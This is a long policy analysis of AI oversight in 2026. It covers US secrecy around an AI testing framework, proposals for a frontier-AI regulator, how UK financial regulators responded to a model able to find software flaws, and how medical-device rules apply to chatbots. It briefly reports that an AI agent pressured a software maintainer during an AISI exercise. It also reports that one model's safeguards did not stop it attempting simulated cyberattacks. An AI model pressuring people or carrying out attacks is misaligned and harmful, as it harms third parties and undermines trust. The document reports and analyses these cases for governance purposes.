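Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies finished their framework for developers by the order's August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this on August 3 but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, White House staff reviewed the framework with companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, and the discussion included open-weight models.

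Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the framework's text (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Uninvited companies did not know what it contained. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, which matters to Britain because its AISI depends on American developers for early access.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued federal agencies over the secrecy (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government then released 132 pages of records. Protect Democracy gave them to the AI researcher and commentator Gary Marcus, who judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation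 framework has been partly revealed*).

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which skills the government fears most. But neither reason applies to the rules about who gets access, for how long and under what protections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that the public should not have to accept AI systems on trust in institutions where evidence could be checked.

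Secrecy also makes it harder to hand over assessments to sector regulators. The order provides for sharing them with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" but does not mention sector regulators, such as those for banks or hospitals. A state insurance supervisor may never learn that a model its insurers use has crossed the NSA's threshold. Even if it did, it could not work out what that meant without the benchmark.

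It is unclear who decides on the sharing. The sentence after the one about sharing gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, which most naturally refers to deciding which models are covered. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took it to include deciding when to share, in a letter published as the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). On that reading, an intelligence agency controls both the sharing and the test.

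### Did the center stop publishing?

Budd wrote in response to reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Wall Street Journal first reported the directive in June, and Gizmodo relayed its account that the directive came amid growing concern about the misuse of advanced models for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Budd treated the directive as reported but unconfirmed. In November, the Associated Press stated as fact that the center had stopped publishing its research.

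That is too broad, because NIST released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 17, six weeks after the order. It has since listed a report on the next version, GLM-5.3, a guide to handling incidents during training and testing, and draft advice on measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities. None of the entries since June assesses an American company's model. The evidence suggests that officials did halt the center's reports in June, and that publication resumed only for Chinese models and general guidance. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the earlier model assessments on NIST's list from the CAISI period also covered Chinese systems.

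The most informative of the later reports is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which describes a joint test with AISI. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to make it open-weight by July 27. The two institutes tested the model on The Last Ones, the same 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used to test Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

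The other test, ExploitBench, measured how far a model could get in turning each of 41 recent flaws into a working attack. The flaws were in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The best American models achieved the worst outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target's computer, on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 achieved it on none, but its safeguards did not stop it from trying, either here or on the simulated network. The American models ran with their safeguards off, so the results compare the models' skill, not how safe each product is for its users.

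Kimi K3 finished the network attack about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, but its average was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, the runner-up in AISI's April test. One success in ten attempts shows that an attack is possible, but the average better indicates how reliably a criminal could carry it out.

This case also shows the limits of an arrangement that depends on developers' cooperation. Moonshot AI has no agreement to give the NSA 30 days' notice, and once people have downloaded a model, no American agency can withdraw it. The remaining option is to reduce exposure and vulnerability, for example by fixing the flaws in a hospital's network before somebody uses the model to attack it. That work belongs to the sectors, which can start early only if the evaluators tell them what they have found.

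A body without legal power influences those outside the government mainly by publishing. Budd made this argument about the center's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reports let American businesses avoid models with serious security weaknesses. If CAISI reports only on Chinese models, a business comparing an American model with a Chinese one gets official evidence about only the Chinese model.

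### Who CAISSI answers to

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Burns's successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information relayed by Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

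The Associated Press reported in November that, according to two former officials, the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI remains formally part of the Commerce Department. Critics told the AP that findings on cybersecurity or biological weapons might be softened to suit the industry, and others thought the move could bring the center more prominence and money.

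A single evaluator can build skills that 15 sector regulators could not each afford, but an administration that dislikes its findings has only one body to silence. Sector regulators are harder to silence together, although presidents can press them too, and none has CAISI's access to unreleased models. Legal independence would protect a hazard-organized body better than dividing it up, but it would take an act of Congress, since a president can undo what a predecessor set up by order.

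### Proposals for a regulator

Three major proposals were before members of Congress in early December 2026, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier AI, give the regulator the power to block a dangerous model, and let stricter state laws stand.

The proposals differ in how much else they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have strong powers in an emergency but weaker ones day to day. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies do with the Food and Drug Administration. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how quickly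 capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, which is a long time given that new models appear every few weeks.

The SAFE AI draft would also detect risks in an unusual way, by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This would cover someone like the maintainer whom an AI agent pressured during AISI's July exercise, if the agent had caused damage. Victims in any sector could bring claims, even if no evaluator had foreseen the hazard. But liability applies only after the harm, and it is little use against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer.

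Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that supervises American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and almost any firm that trades securities for the public must join. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

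The model appeals for AI mainly for practical reasons. A body with industry money could pay salaries that a $10 million government center cannot, and could change its tests without waiting for Congress. The usual worry is that an industry will go easy on itself. The law addresses this in FINRA's case, because firms cannot leave FINRA and stay in business, and a public agency can overrule it. An AI version without those two features would be another voluntary agreement, and a developer that disliked a finding could resign.

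Most proposed rules for frontier AI would apply to a model once it passes some threshold, commonly the amount of computing used to train it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes applying them instead to a developer once it passes a threshold such as yearly spending on AI research. Ball contributed to the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan.

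One of their reasons is that training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do, because developers are finding other ways to improve models. Another is that some dangers arise before there is any product to test. A company may use a powerful model internally for months, or a spy may steal it. A regulator of the company could inspect its security and its internal use of AI, which no test of a finished model can cover.

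Their approach would miss small organizations with dangerous specialties and foreign developers with no American business to regulate. The protein models in AISI's filtering study were tiny compared with frontier models, and a university could train a similar one without coming near a spending threshold. To cover these cases, a government needs some rule based on the hazard itself, whoever builds the model.

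Others oppose creating a new regulator. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 advised Congress against creating a federal rulemaking body for AI and favored existing agencies with subject expertise. These agencies already have inspectors, legal powers and knowledge of their sectors, and what they know about a hospital ward or a trading floor still applies when it adopts a new kind of software. They could also start at once, whereas a new regulator would spend its first years hiring.

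The argument holds for products with a clear setting, such as a tool that reads X-rays. It does not address faults in general-purpose models, which no sector agency could order a developer to fix for everyone. The administration seems to accept this, at least for cyberattacks. Less than three months after publishing the framework, it set up a central test for that hazard, though without a rulemaking body.

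The table compares these proposals with the present order.

| Arrangement | What brings a model or firm within it | Power over the developer | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A secret cyber threshold | None under the order | Biology, and developers that decline |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier AI | Can block a dangerous model | Everyday safety practice |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Approval before release | Downloaded foreign models |
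| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier AI | Blocking, limits on growth, liability | The 18 months before most of it starts |
| FINRA-style body | Membership of the industry | Fines and expulsion, if membership is compulsory | Firms that use AI but do not build it |
| Entity-based regulation | The developer's size or spending | Rules for the whole company | Small, specialized developers |
| Existing agencies | The sector where someone uses AI | Usually none | Faults common to many sectors |

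Most of the new proposals treat frontier AI development as an industry with its own regulator, as banking has, so they do not fit neatly into either the sector or the hazard approach. The regulator would presumably organize its tests by hazard, since it could hardly test a model separately for every sector that might buy it. This would give hazard testers the legal power they now lack.

However, it would not tell them what a finding means in a hospital, and a developer might pass every test while a clinic used its model to set drug doses with nobody checking. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* calls this a "free pass". To prevent it, a frontier regulator would need to work with the sector agencies.

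### New York's office inside a financial regulator

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek fines from companies that fail to report or make false statements. The act's oversight office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers.

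The office covers developers based on the models they build, regardless of any connection to finance. The department already has experience supervising large companies that would prefer less oversight, and it has enforced cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers for years. The risk is that its staff will recognize what an AI incident means for an insurer sooner than what it means for a hospital. The state also learns less from an incident report than from a test, because the report covers only what the company noticed and considered serious.

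New York and the federal government have thus both given a job that covers every sector to an institution built for finance. Unlike CAISI, financial supervisors have the power to compel the firms they oversee and know in detail how those firms fail.

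## Financial regulators and AI that can find software flaws

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Britain's financial regulators had wide powers over the banks that criminals might attack with such a model, but none over Anthropic. AISI could test the model but could not give anyone orders. British policy relies on sector regulators and AISI working together, and Mythos was an early test of that cooperation.

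### Shared principles, separate regulators

The policy dates from a March 2023 white paper. The government set out five principles for AI (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge a decision) and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It gave the principles no legal force and created no AI regulator. A banking supervisor and a medical regulator could therefore ask for quite different evidence that a system was safe, and no regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model itself.

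The policy was largely unchanged in late 2026. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance, still had to account for "the absence of a dedicated AI regulator" or a cross-sector AI law. In October, an official at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said the regulator would not advocate a change in the law (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

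The FCA supervises how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Bank of England, the central bank, oversees the stability of the financial system, and its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) checks that banks and insurers are sound. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, leads within government on the sector's resilience. It also promotes AI in finance. In November it reappointed two bank technology executives as "AI champions" to speed up adoption, Business Quarter's *Treasury extends financial services AI initiative* (2026) reported.

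### From the announcement to the joint statement

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7. By April 12 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury were holding urgent talks with major banks and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Express Tribune (2026). AISI published its evaluation on April 13, so the regulators were responding to the developer's announcement before the public test results came out.

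It is unclear whether AISI had warned them privately. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, spoke of waking up to learn that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to City AM's *Bank of England*. He does not seem to have had much notice.

The regulators already had a forum for the problem, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). The Bank co-chairs it with UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Its members include the FCA, the Treasury, the NCSC, eight of the biggest banks, four providers of financial infrastructure and two insurers, according to Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic’s Mythos*. The Bank put Mythos on the agenda within a week of the announcement, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026).

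CMORG met on April 22 and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg Government's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). This was weak evidence of readiness because the group includes the banks themselves, which had first heard of the model only two weeks earlier. In May the group met again with the NCSC and AISI, according to Bailey's letter to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026). The group also ran a webinar for firms on May 14.

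The FCA, the Bank and the Treasury published their joint statement the following day, less than six weeks after the announcement. They were less reassuring than CMORG, and warned that firms that had spent too little on basic security would probably become increasingly exposed. The two messages are compatible because CMORG's members are mostly large institutions, while the joint statement covered every regulated firm.

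### Whose evidence the statement rests on

The three authorities wrote in the statement that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and were faster, cheaper and available on a greater scale, but they cited no evaluation.

AISI's tests are the most likely source of the joint statement, because the Bank relied on them soon afterwards. Bailey's July letter cites AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and UK Finance (2026) notes that the Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* uses AISI's results. Outside the UK, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, also drew on AISI's suite of 95 short cyber tasks in a bulletin. It reported a 68.6% pass rate for Mythos at expert level, slightly below the 73% AISI published in April. The NCSC's intelligence and Anthropic's own account may also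 have contributed to the joint statement.

If AISI was the source, its finding was repeated without some of its qualifications. AISI had tested Mythos on simulated networks without active defenders, and had not compared it with a skilled attacker on a real bank's network.

The qualifications had returned by July, when Mills quoted AISI's caveat that it could not say whether Mythos would be able to attack well-defended systems. Bailey told the committee much the same, adding that the best models still struggled to work reliably and covertly in realistic conditions and could be costly to run at scale. Banks need these qualifications to decide how much to spend on defense. The blunter statement in May probably did little harm, since faster repair of software flaws was good advice either way.

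### How the finding reached the banks

The hand-over from evaluator to bank had four steps.

1. AISI measured what the models could do and published the results.
2. The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury, with the NCSC's help, worked out what those results could mean for finance.
3. CMORG passed the conclusions to firms through its meetings, the webinar and written guidance on June 4. The guidance warned that the time firms take to repair flaws might have to fall from weeks to days, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).
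4. Supervisors began asking individual firms how well they had prepared.

In the second step, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, judged that repairing software could itself become a danger to the system, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). No test of a model could have shown this. Banks have to test each repair before installing it, because a faulty one can stop payments, just as an attacker can. If one repair in 200 causes an outage, a bank that installs ten a month has an outage about every 20 months, but a bank that has to install 100 a month has one about every two months. If many banks rush to install the same faulty repair, they may all fail together.

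There is real pressure to hurry. By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, which banks also use.

The committee thought the danger to finance would depend on how fast models improved, how soon criminals got them, and how well firms adapted. AISI can measure how fast models improve and, by tracking open-weight models, help estimate how soon criminals will get them. The Bank has real power only over how well firms adapt.

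The route worked quickly, but it depended on goodwill and existing contacts. Before the Mythos announcement, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the Bank was already working closely with AISI. The FCA's link may have been weaker, since Mills recommended in July that it make sure it had "appropriate relationships with AISI".

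It was also not entirely clear who was in charge. When the Treasury Committee asked which authority led on the problem in finance, Bailey replied that it was "inherently a shared responsibility" between regulators, government and the security agencies. Sharing responsibility may work for writing guidance, but it could cause delay during an attack on several banks at once. Mills recommended that the authorities agree in advance on roles, communication channels and criteria for escalating an AI incident, then rehearse them.

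### What firms have to do, and why only firms

The three authorities asked firms to act in five areas.

| Area | What firms should do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Make sure the board understands the risk and considers it when deciding what to spend, including on systems that suppliers no longer support |
| Software flaws | Find, rank and repair them faster and more often, automating the work where appropriate |
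| Suppliers | Keep track of outside software, including open-source code, and be ready to repair many flaws that others report |
| Protection | Restrict access to networks and data, and consider defenses that use AI |
| Recovery | Restore services quickly after an attack |

The authorities said in a footnote that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations", but it may still change what supervisors accept. The law firm Baker McKenzie advised clients that supervisors would judge their existing controls against a more dangerous environment. A rule that requires adequate defenses gets stricter as attackers improve, even if its wording stays the same. Bailey similarly pointed out that firms must be able to survive "severe but plausible" disruptions, and that frontier AI makes worse disruptions plausible.

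This flexibility is one reason the authorities could respond in weeks. New rules normally require a consultation, and in July the Bank and the PRA were still preparing one on cyber risk.

The other reason the statement is about banks is that British financial law regulates specific activities, such as taking deposits or arranging insurance. Mills notes that the FCA can regulate anyone who carries out such an activity, including a dentist. Training a general-purpose model is not a regulated activity, so the regulators could not order Anthropic to delay Mythos, strengthen its safeguards or give British banks early access.

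At Bailey's request, however, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities that Bailey chairs, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* also mentions the Bank's calls for more international coordination on testing frontier models before wider release, so the sector regulator was in effect asking for a stronger hazard evaluator.

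In June, a US export-control directive on Anthropic's top models showed how little control Britain had over access to them. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials then signaled there was "zero chance" of a British exemption. British regulators sharpened their warnings about AI afterward, according to *UK financial regulators' tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026). Bailey wanted banks to use the latest models available to find their own flaws before attackers did. The Bank could press them to fix flaws within days, but it could not get them the best tool for finding those flaws.

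### What a financial supervisor has that AISI lacks

Supervisors' most useful tool may be the operational resilience rules. A firm must identify its important services, such as payments, set the longest disruption it could tolerate to each, and show that it can recover within that limit. As Bailey explained, this approach assumes that disruption will happen. A supervisor can therefore demand better recovery plans without knowing exactly how good Mythos is at breaking into systems. The Bank is considering whether to expect more for the most critical systems, such as the ability to rebuild them from scratch in an isolated environment, or a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service.

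Supervisors can also make firms prove their claims. The Bank requires banks to undergo stress tests, which assess how they would cope with an imagined crisis, and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into their systems. A penetration test that used a frontier model could help answer the question AISI left open, because it would target a real network with active defenders. The Bank's planned cyber exercises are likely to focus more on attacks that hit several firms at once through a shared supplier.

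A third power is over individuals. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm must name the person responsible for each important area of its business, and the FCA must approve the appointment. That manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules. An executive who ignored the joint statement would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack. Mills expects the regime to come under strain as AI systems make more decisions on their own, because managers will find it harder to show that they had meaningful control.

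The newest tool lets regulators oversee companies outside the financial sector. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system (FCA, *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*). The first four designations took effect on July 13 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). They cover cloud and technology businesses belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies must now test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to the regulators, according to Tech Monitor. The law firm Lewis Silkin expects more designations (*UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

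The Treasury could designate a model developer in the same way. Breeden confirmed that a provider of AI services would qualify if its failure put financial stability at risk. Designation would give the Bank some authority over how reliable a developer's service is, but not over what other people can do with its models, which was the problem Mythos posed. The regime deals with failures in services that a company provides to financial firms, for example if a model that many banks use to detect fraud went offline. It would not cover a criminal using Mythos to attack a bank, because the attack would not involve a failure in anything the bank had bought from Anthropic.

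### The Treasury Committee's complaint

MPs had criticized the same authorities three months before Mythos, in the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on January 20. Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026) reported that more than three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI by then, and that the MPs said a "wait and see" approach left the public and the economy at risk of "serious harm".

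The MPs complained that the authorities were underusing two tools they already had. The Bank and the FCA ran no stress tests specific to AI, and the Treasury had not designated any critical third parties since the regime began in 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The MPs asked the authorities to run AI stress tests and to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. They also wanted the FCA to explain by then how its consumer protection rules apply to AI and what it expects senior managers to understand, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*.

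Breeden replied for the Bank on April 1 and rejected the charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank had discussed AI with firms since 2022, surveyed their use of it every two years, and listed external cyber threats among its four main concerns about AI. It was studying whether AI trading agents might all buy or sell at once, and was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber tests. Breeden wrote that financial firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system.

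Anthropic announced Mythos six days later. Breeden's judgment about firms' own use of AI may well have been right, but this threat did not depend on whether any bank used AI. The Bank had foreseen the danger in general terms and had a working forum ready when it arrived, which counts against the MPs' charge. The MPs had a better case on the tools themselves. The first designations, in July, covered large cloud companies but not Anthropic or OpenAI. In a letter that month, Bailey still described the Bank as "working to incorporate" AI scenarios into its tests, much as Breeden had in April. The FCA planned to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year, according to the law firm Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026).

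### The Mills Review and the edge of the perimeter

In July, Sheldon Mills, a departing senior FCA official, went further and said that Britain should review whether general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). The FCA's board had commissioned Mills to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, but his recommendations do not bind the board.

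Mills looked at the models mainly because of financial advice, not cyberattacks. About 26% of people in the review's research trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, and few realized that they might have no formal way to get compensation if it went wrong. A human adviser needs the FCA's permission to recommend a particular pension, but a chatbot can tell millions of people something very similar without it. Mills recommended that the FCA study the problem within three to six months, then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to change which activities need its permission, or change nothing.

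Other recommendations would expand the FCA's role without creating an AI regulator. The FCA could ask to extend its powers over critical third parties beyond risks to the whole financial system, and to use some of the competition authority's consumer protection powers directly. Mills also proposed that the FCA's AI Lab, where firms already test their uses of AI, assess how models behave in regulated financial services, for instance whether a firm can explain and audit a model's decisions. AISI's hazard tests don't cover this, though a lab at every regulator would duplicate much of the work.

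The FCA welcomed the review but showed little interest in new legislation. In announcing its response, it credited its existing principles-based approach with helping it keep pace with AI. *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026) reported in September that members of the House of Lords had challenged the regulator on whether platforms like ChatGPT should come within its remit. In October the FCA refused to advocate legislation, but it could still carry out the study Mills wanted and issue new guidance. However, a chatbot developer outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter has no duty to follow that guidance.

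### The same flaws in other sectors

Financial regulators were the first in Britain to respond to Mythos, according to Computing. Hospitals, councils and power companies run much of the same software as banks, so the same flaws put them at risk. They could read AISI's findings and the NCSC's advice, which were public. But sectors differ in whether anyone turns that advice into specific instructions and checks that organizations follow them.

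The 2017 WannaCry attack showed that warning organizations about a software flaw does not ensure that they fix it. WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands payment, disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. The National Audit Office found that NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had told trusts to repair the relevant flaw weeks earlier. But NHS Digital had no power to make them do so, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had.

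Regulations in 2018 required large operators in energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure to protect their systems, but did not cover local councils. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen the rules for critical sectors, and Bailey was optimistic that it would help if the authorities implemented it well. But organizations with a legal duty to protect their systems still need money to repair them. A profitable bank can hire more engineers, while a hospital may have to choose between replacing an old scanner's software and treating more patients.

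Weak protection in other sectors also threatens the banks. Bailey told the committee that finance depends on energy and telecoms, so an attack that cut off either could stop payments even if every bank had repaired its own systems. Some technology suppliers that are too small to count as critical third parties may provide important services to several sectors. The Bank can make the firms it regulates manage the risk from such a supplier, but a hospital that uses the same supplier benefits only if pressure from the banks leads the supplier to repair the product for all its customers.

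## Medical regulators and general-purpose chatbots

Medical-device regulators have power over products, and a computer program can be a medical device, so they can sometimes regulate an AI developer directly. Financial supervisors, by contrast, regulate firms that carry out certain activities, and training a model is not one of them. The medical-device regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in Britain. Whether either agency can act on a program depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do.

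### The intended-use test

American law defines a device to include software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing them, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 likewise cover articles with an intended medical purpose, as described in the MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products*. Regulators need some such limit because people can use almost anything to look after their health, including search engines and kitchen scales.

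A maker's own words are the main, but not the only, evidence of intent. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a product's functions can also bring it under FDA oversight, so a company cannot always avoid that oversight by leaving the word "diagnosis" off the label.

The FDA still does not regulate all software with a medical purpose. In 2016 Congress excluded certain programs that help clinicians make decisions from device rules. One condition, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not rely mainly on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* notes that device rules still apply to medical software for patients and caregivers. The FDA also does not regulate many low-risk wellness products.

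In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the MHRA applied the British test to large language models, which power chatbots. A model is unlikely to be a medical device if it serves only general purposes and its developer makes no medical claims for it, but it is likely to be one if somebody develops or adapts it for a medical purpose, or claims it has one.

Suppose two companies build products on the same model. One advertises a symptom checker, and the other sells an assistant for any task. A user with a sudden, severe headache types the same message into both and gets the same advice. In Britain, probably only the symptom checker is a medical device, so only its maker needs clinical evidence.

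| Product | Stated purpose | Is it a regulated device? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that marks suspected tumors on scans | Diagnosis | Yes, in both countries |
| Software that suggests treatments to a doctor and shows its reasons | Supporting a clinician's judgment | Often not in the United States |
| Tool that transcribes a consultation and drafts a letter | Record-keeping | Not in Britain, if that is all it is for |
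| Chatbot adapted to assess patients' symptoms | Medical advice | Likely in both |
| General-purpose chatbot | Nothing specifically medical | Unlikely in Britain, and not at present in the United States |

The test suits a program that can do only one thing. A tumor detector cannot give advice on chest pain, but a chatbot sold for drafting emails often will if asked. The MHRA tests new ways of regulating AI devices through a program called AI Airlock. Its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* found that a maker's intent does not always determine what a language model produces. In 2026 the MHRA told makers of transcription tools to design against foreseeable misuse. It treats a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" as a safety warning with limited value, according to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*.

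### What a device maker has to show

The maker of a product regulated as a medical device must produce evidence that it is safe in normal use and performs as intended. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and generally demands more evidence for the riskier ones. Producing this evidence can be hard for a company that builds on someone else's language model. The MHRA warned in 2023 that the documents needed to meet common software standards might not exist, or that the model's developer might hold them.

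Regulators also have to deal with changes after approval. The FDA uses a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker sets out the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The MHRA has tried something similar on a language-model tool, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*.

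British makers of medical devices must monitor their products after sale, report and investigate serious problems, fix them and tell customers, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). American makers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These reports give a regulator an advantage over an evaluator that examines a model only before release, because they can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for.

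The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images and underlies chatbots like ChatGPT, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The FDA may authorize some generative devices later, since it has given a few a "breakthrough" designation, including two that draft reports on chest X-rays. A pilot program also lets some companies collect data from real use without first getting authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

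For now, many companies avoid the question of whether the FDA regulates their products. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling paperwork.

### When people use the model

A randomized trial led from the University of Oxford shows why regulators might want to examine how people use a chatbot as well as the model behind it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults invented medical scenarios and asked what they would do.

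Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each participant answered up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

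The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later had a language model play the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People in the control group | More often than people using a model | About as often as people using a model |

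Chatbots made people no better at deciding what to do and worse at working out what might be wrong. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left out important symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The larger problem came afterwards, when users left the right suggestion out of their answers. The models gave them an average of 2.2 suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When two users described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

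The usual tests of models alone would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Results from simulated patients only weakly predicted people's choice of response, and did not predict how well people identified conditions.

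These percentages probably don't describe today's chatbots. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also not ill or frightened. But better exam scores would not show that the gap has closed, because this trial found poor results despite high scores. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out.

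The trial supports the objection that safety is not a property of the model, at least for medical advice. It matters less for AISI's hazard tests, which measure the most a model can do. A health regulator needs to know what ordinary people will get from the model, including those who describe their symptoms badly.

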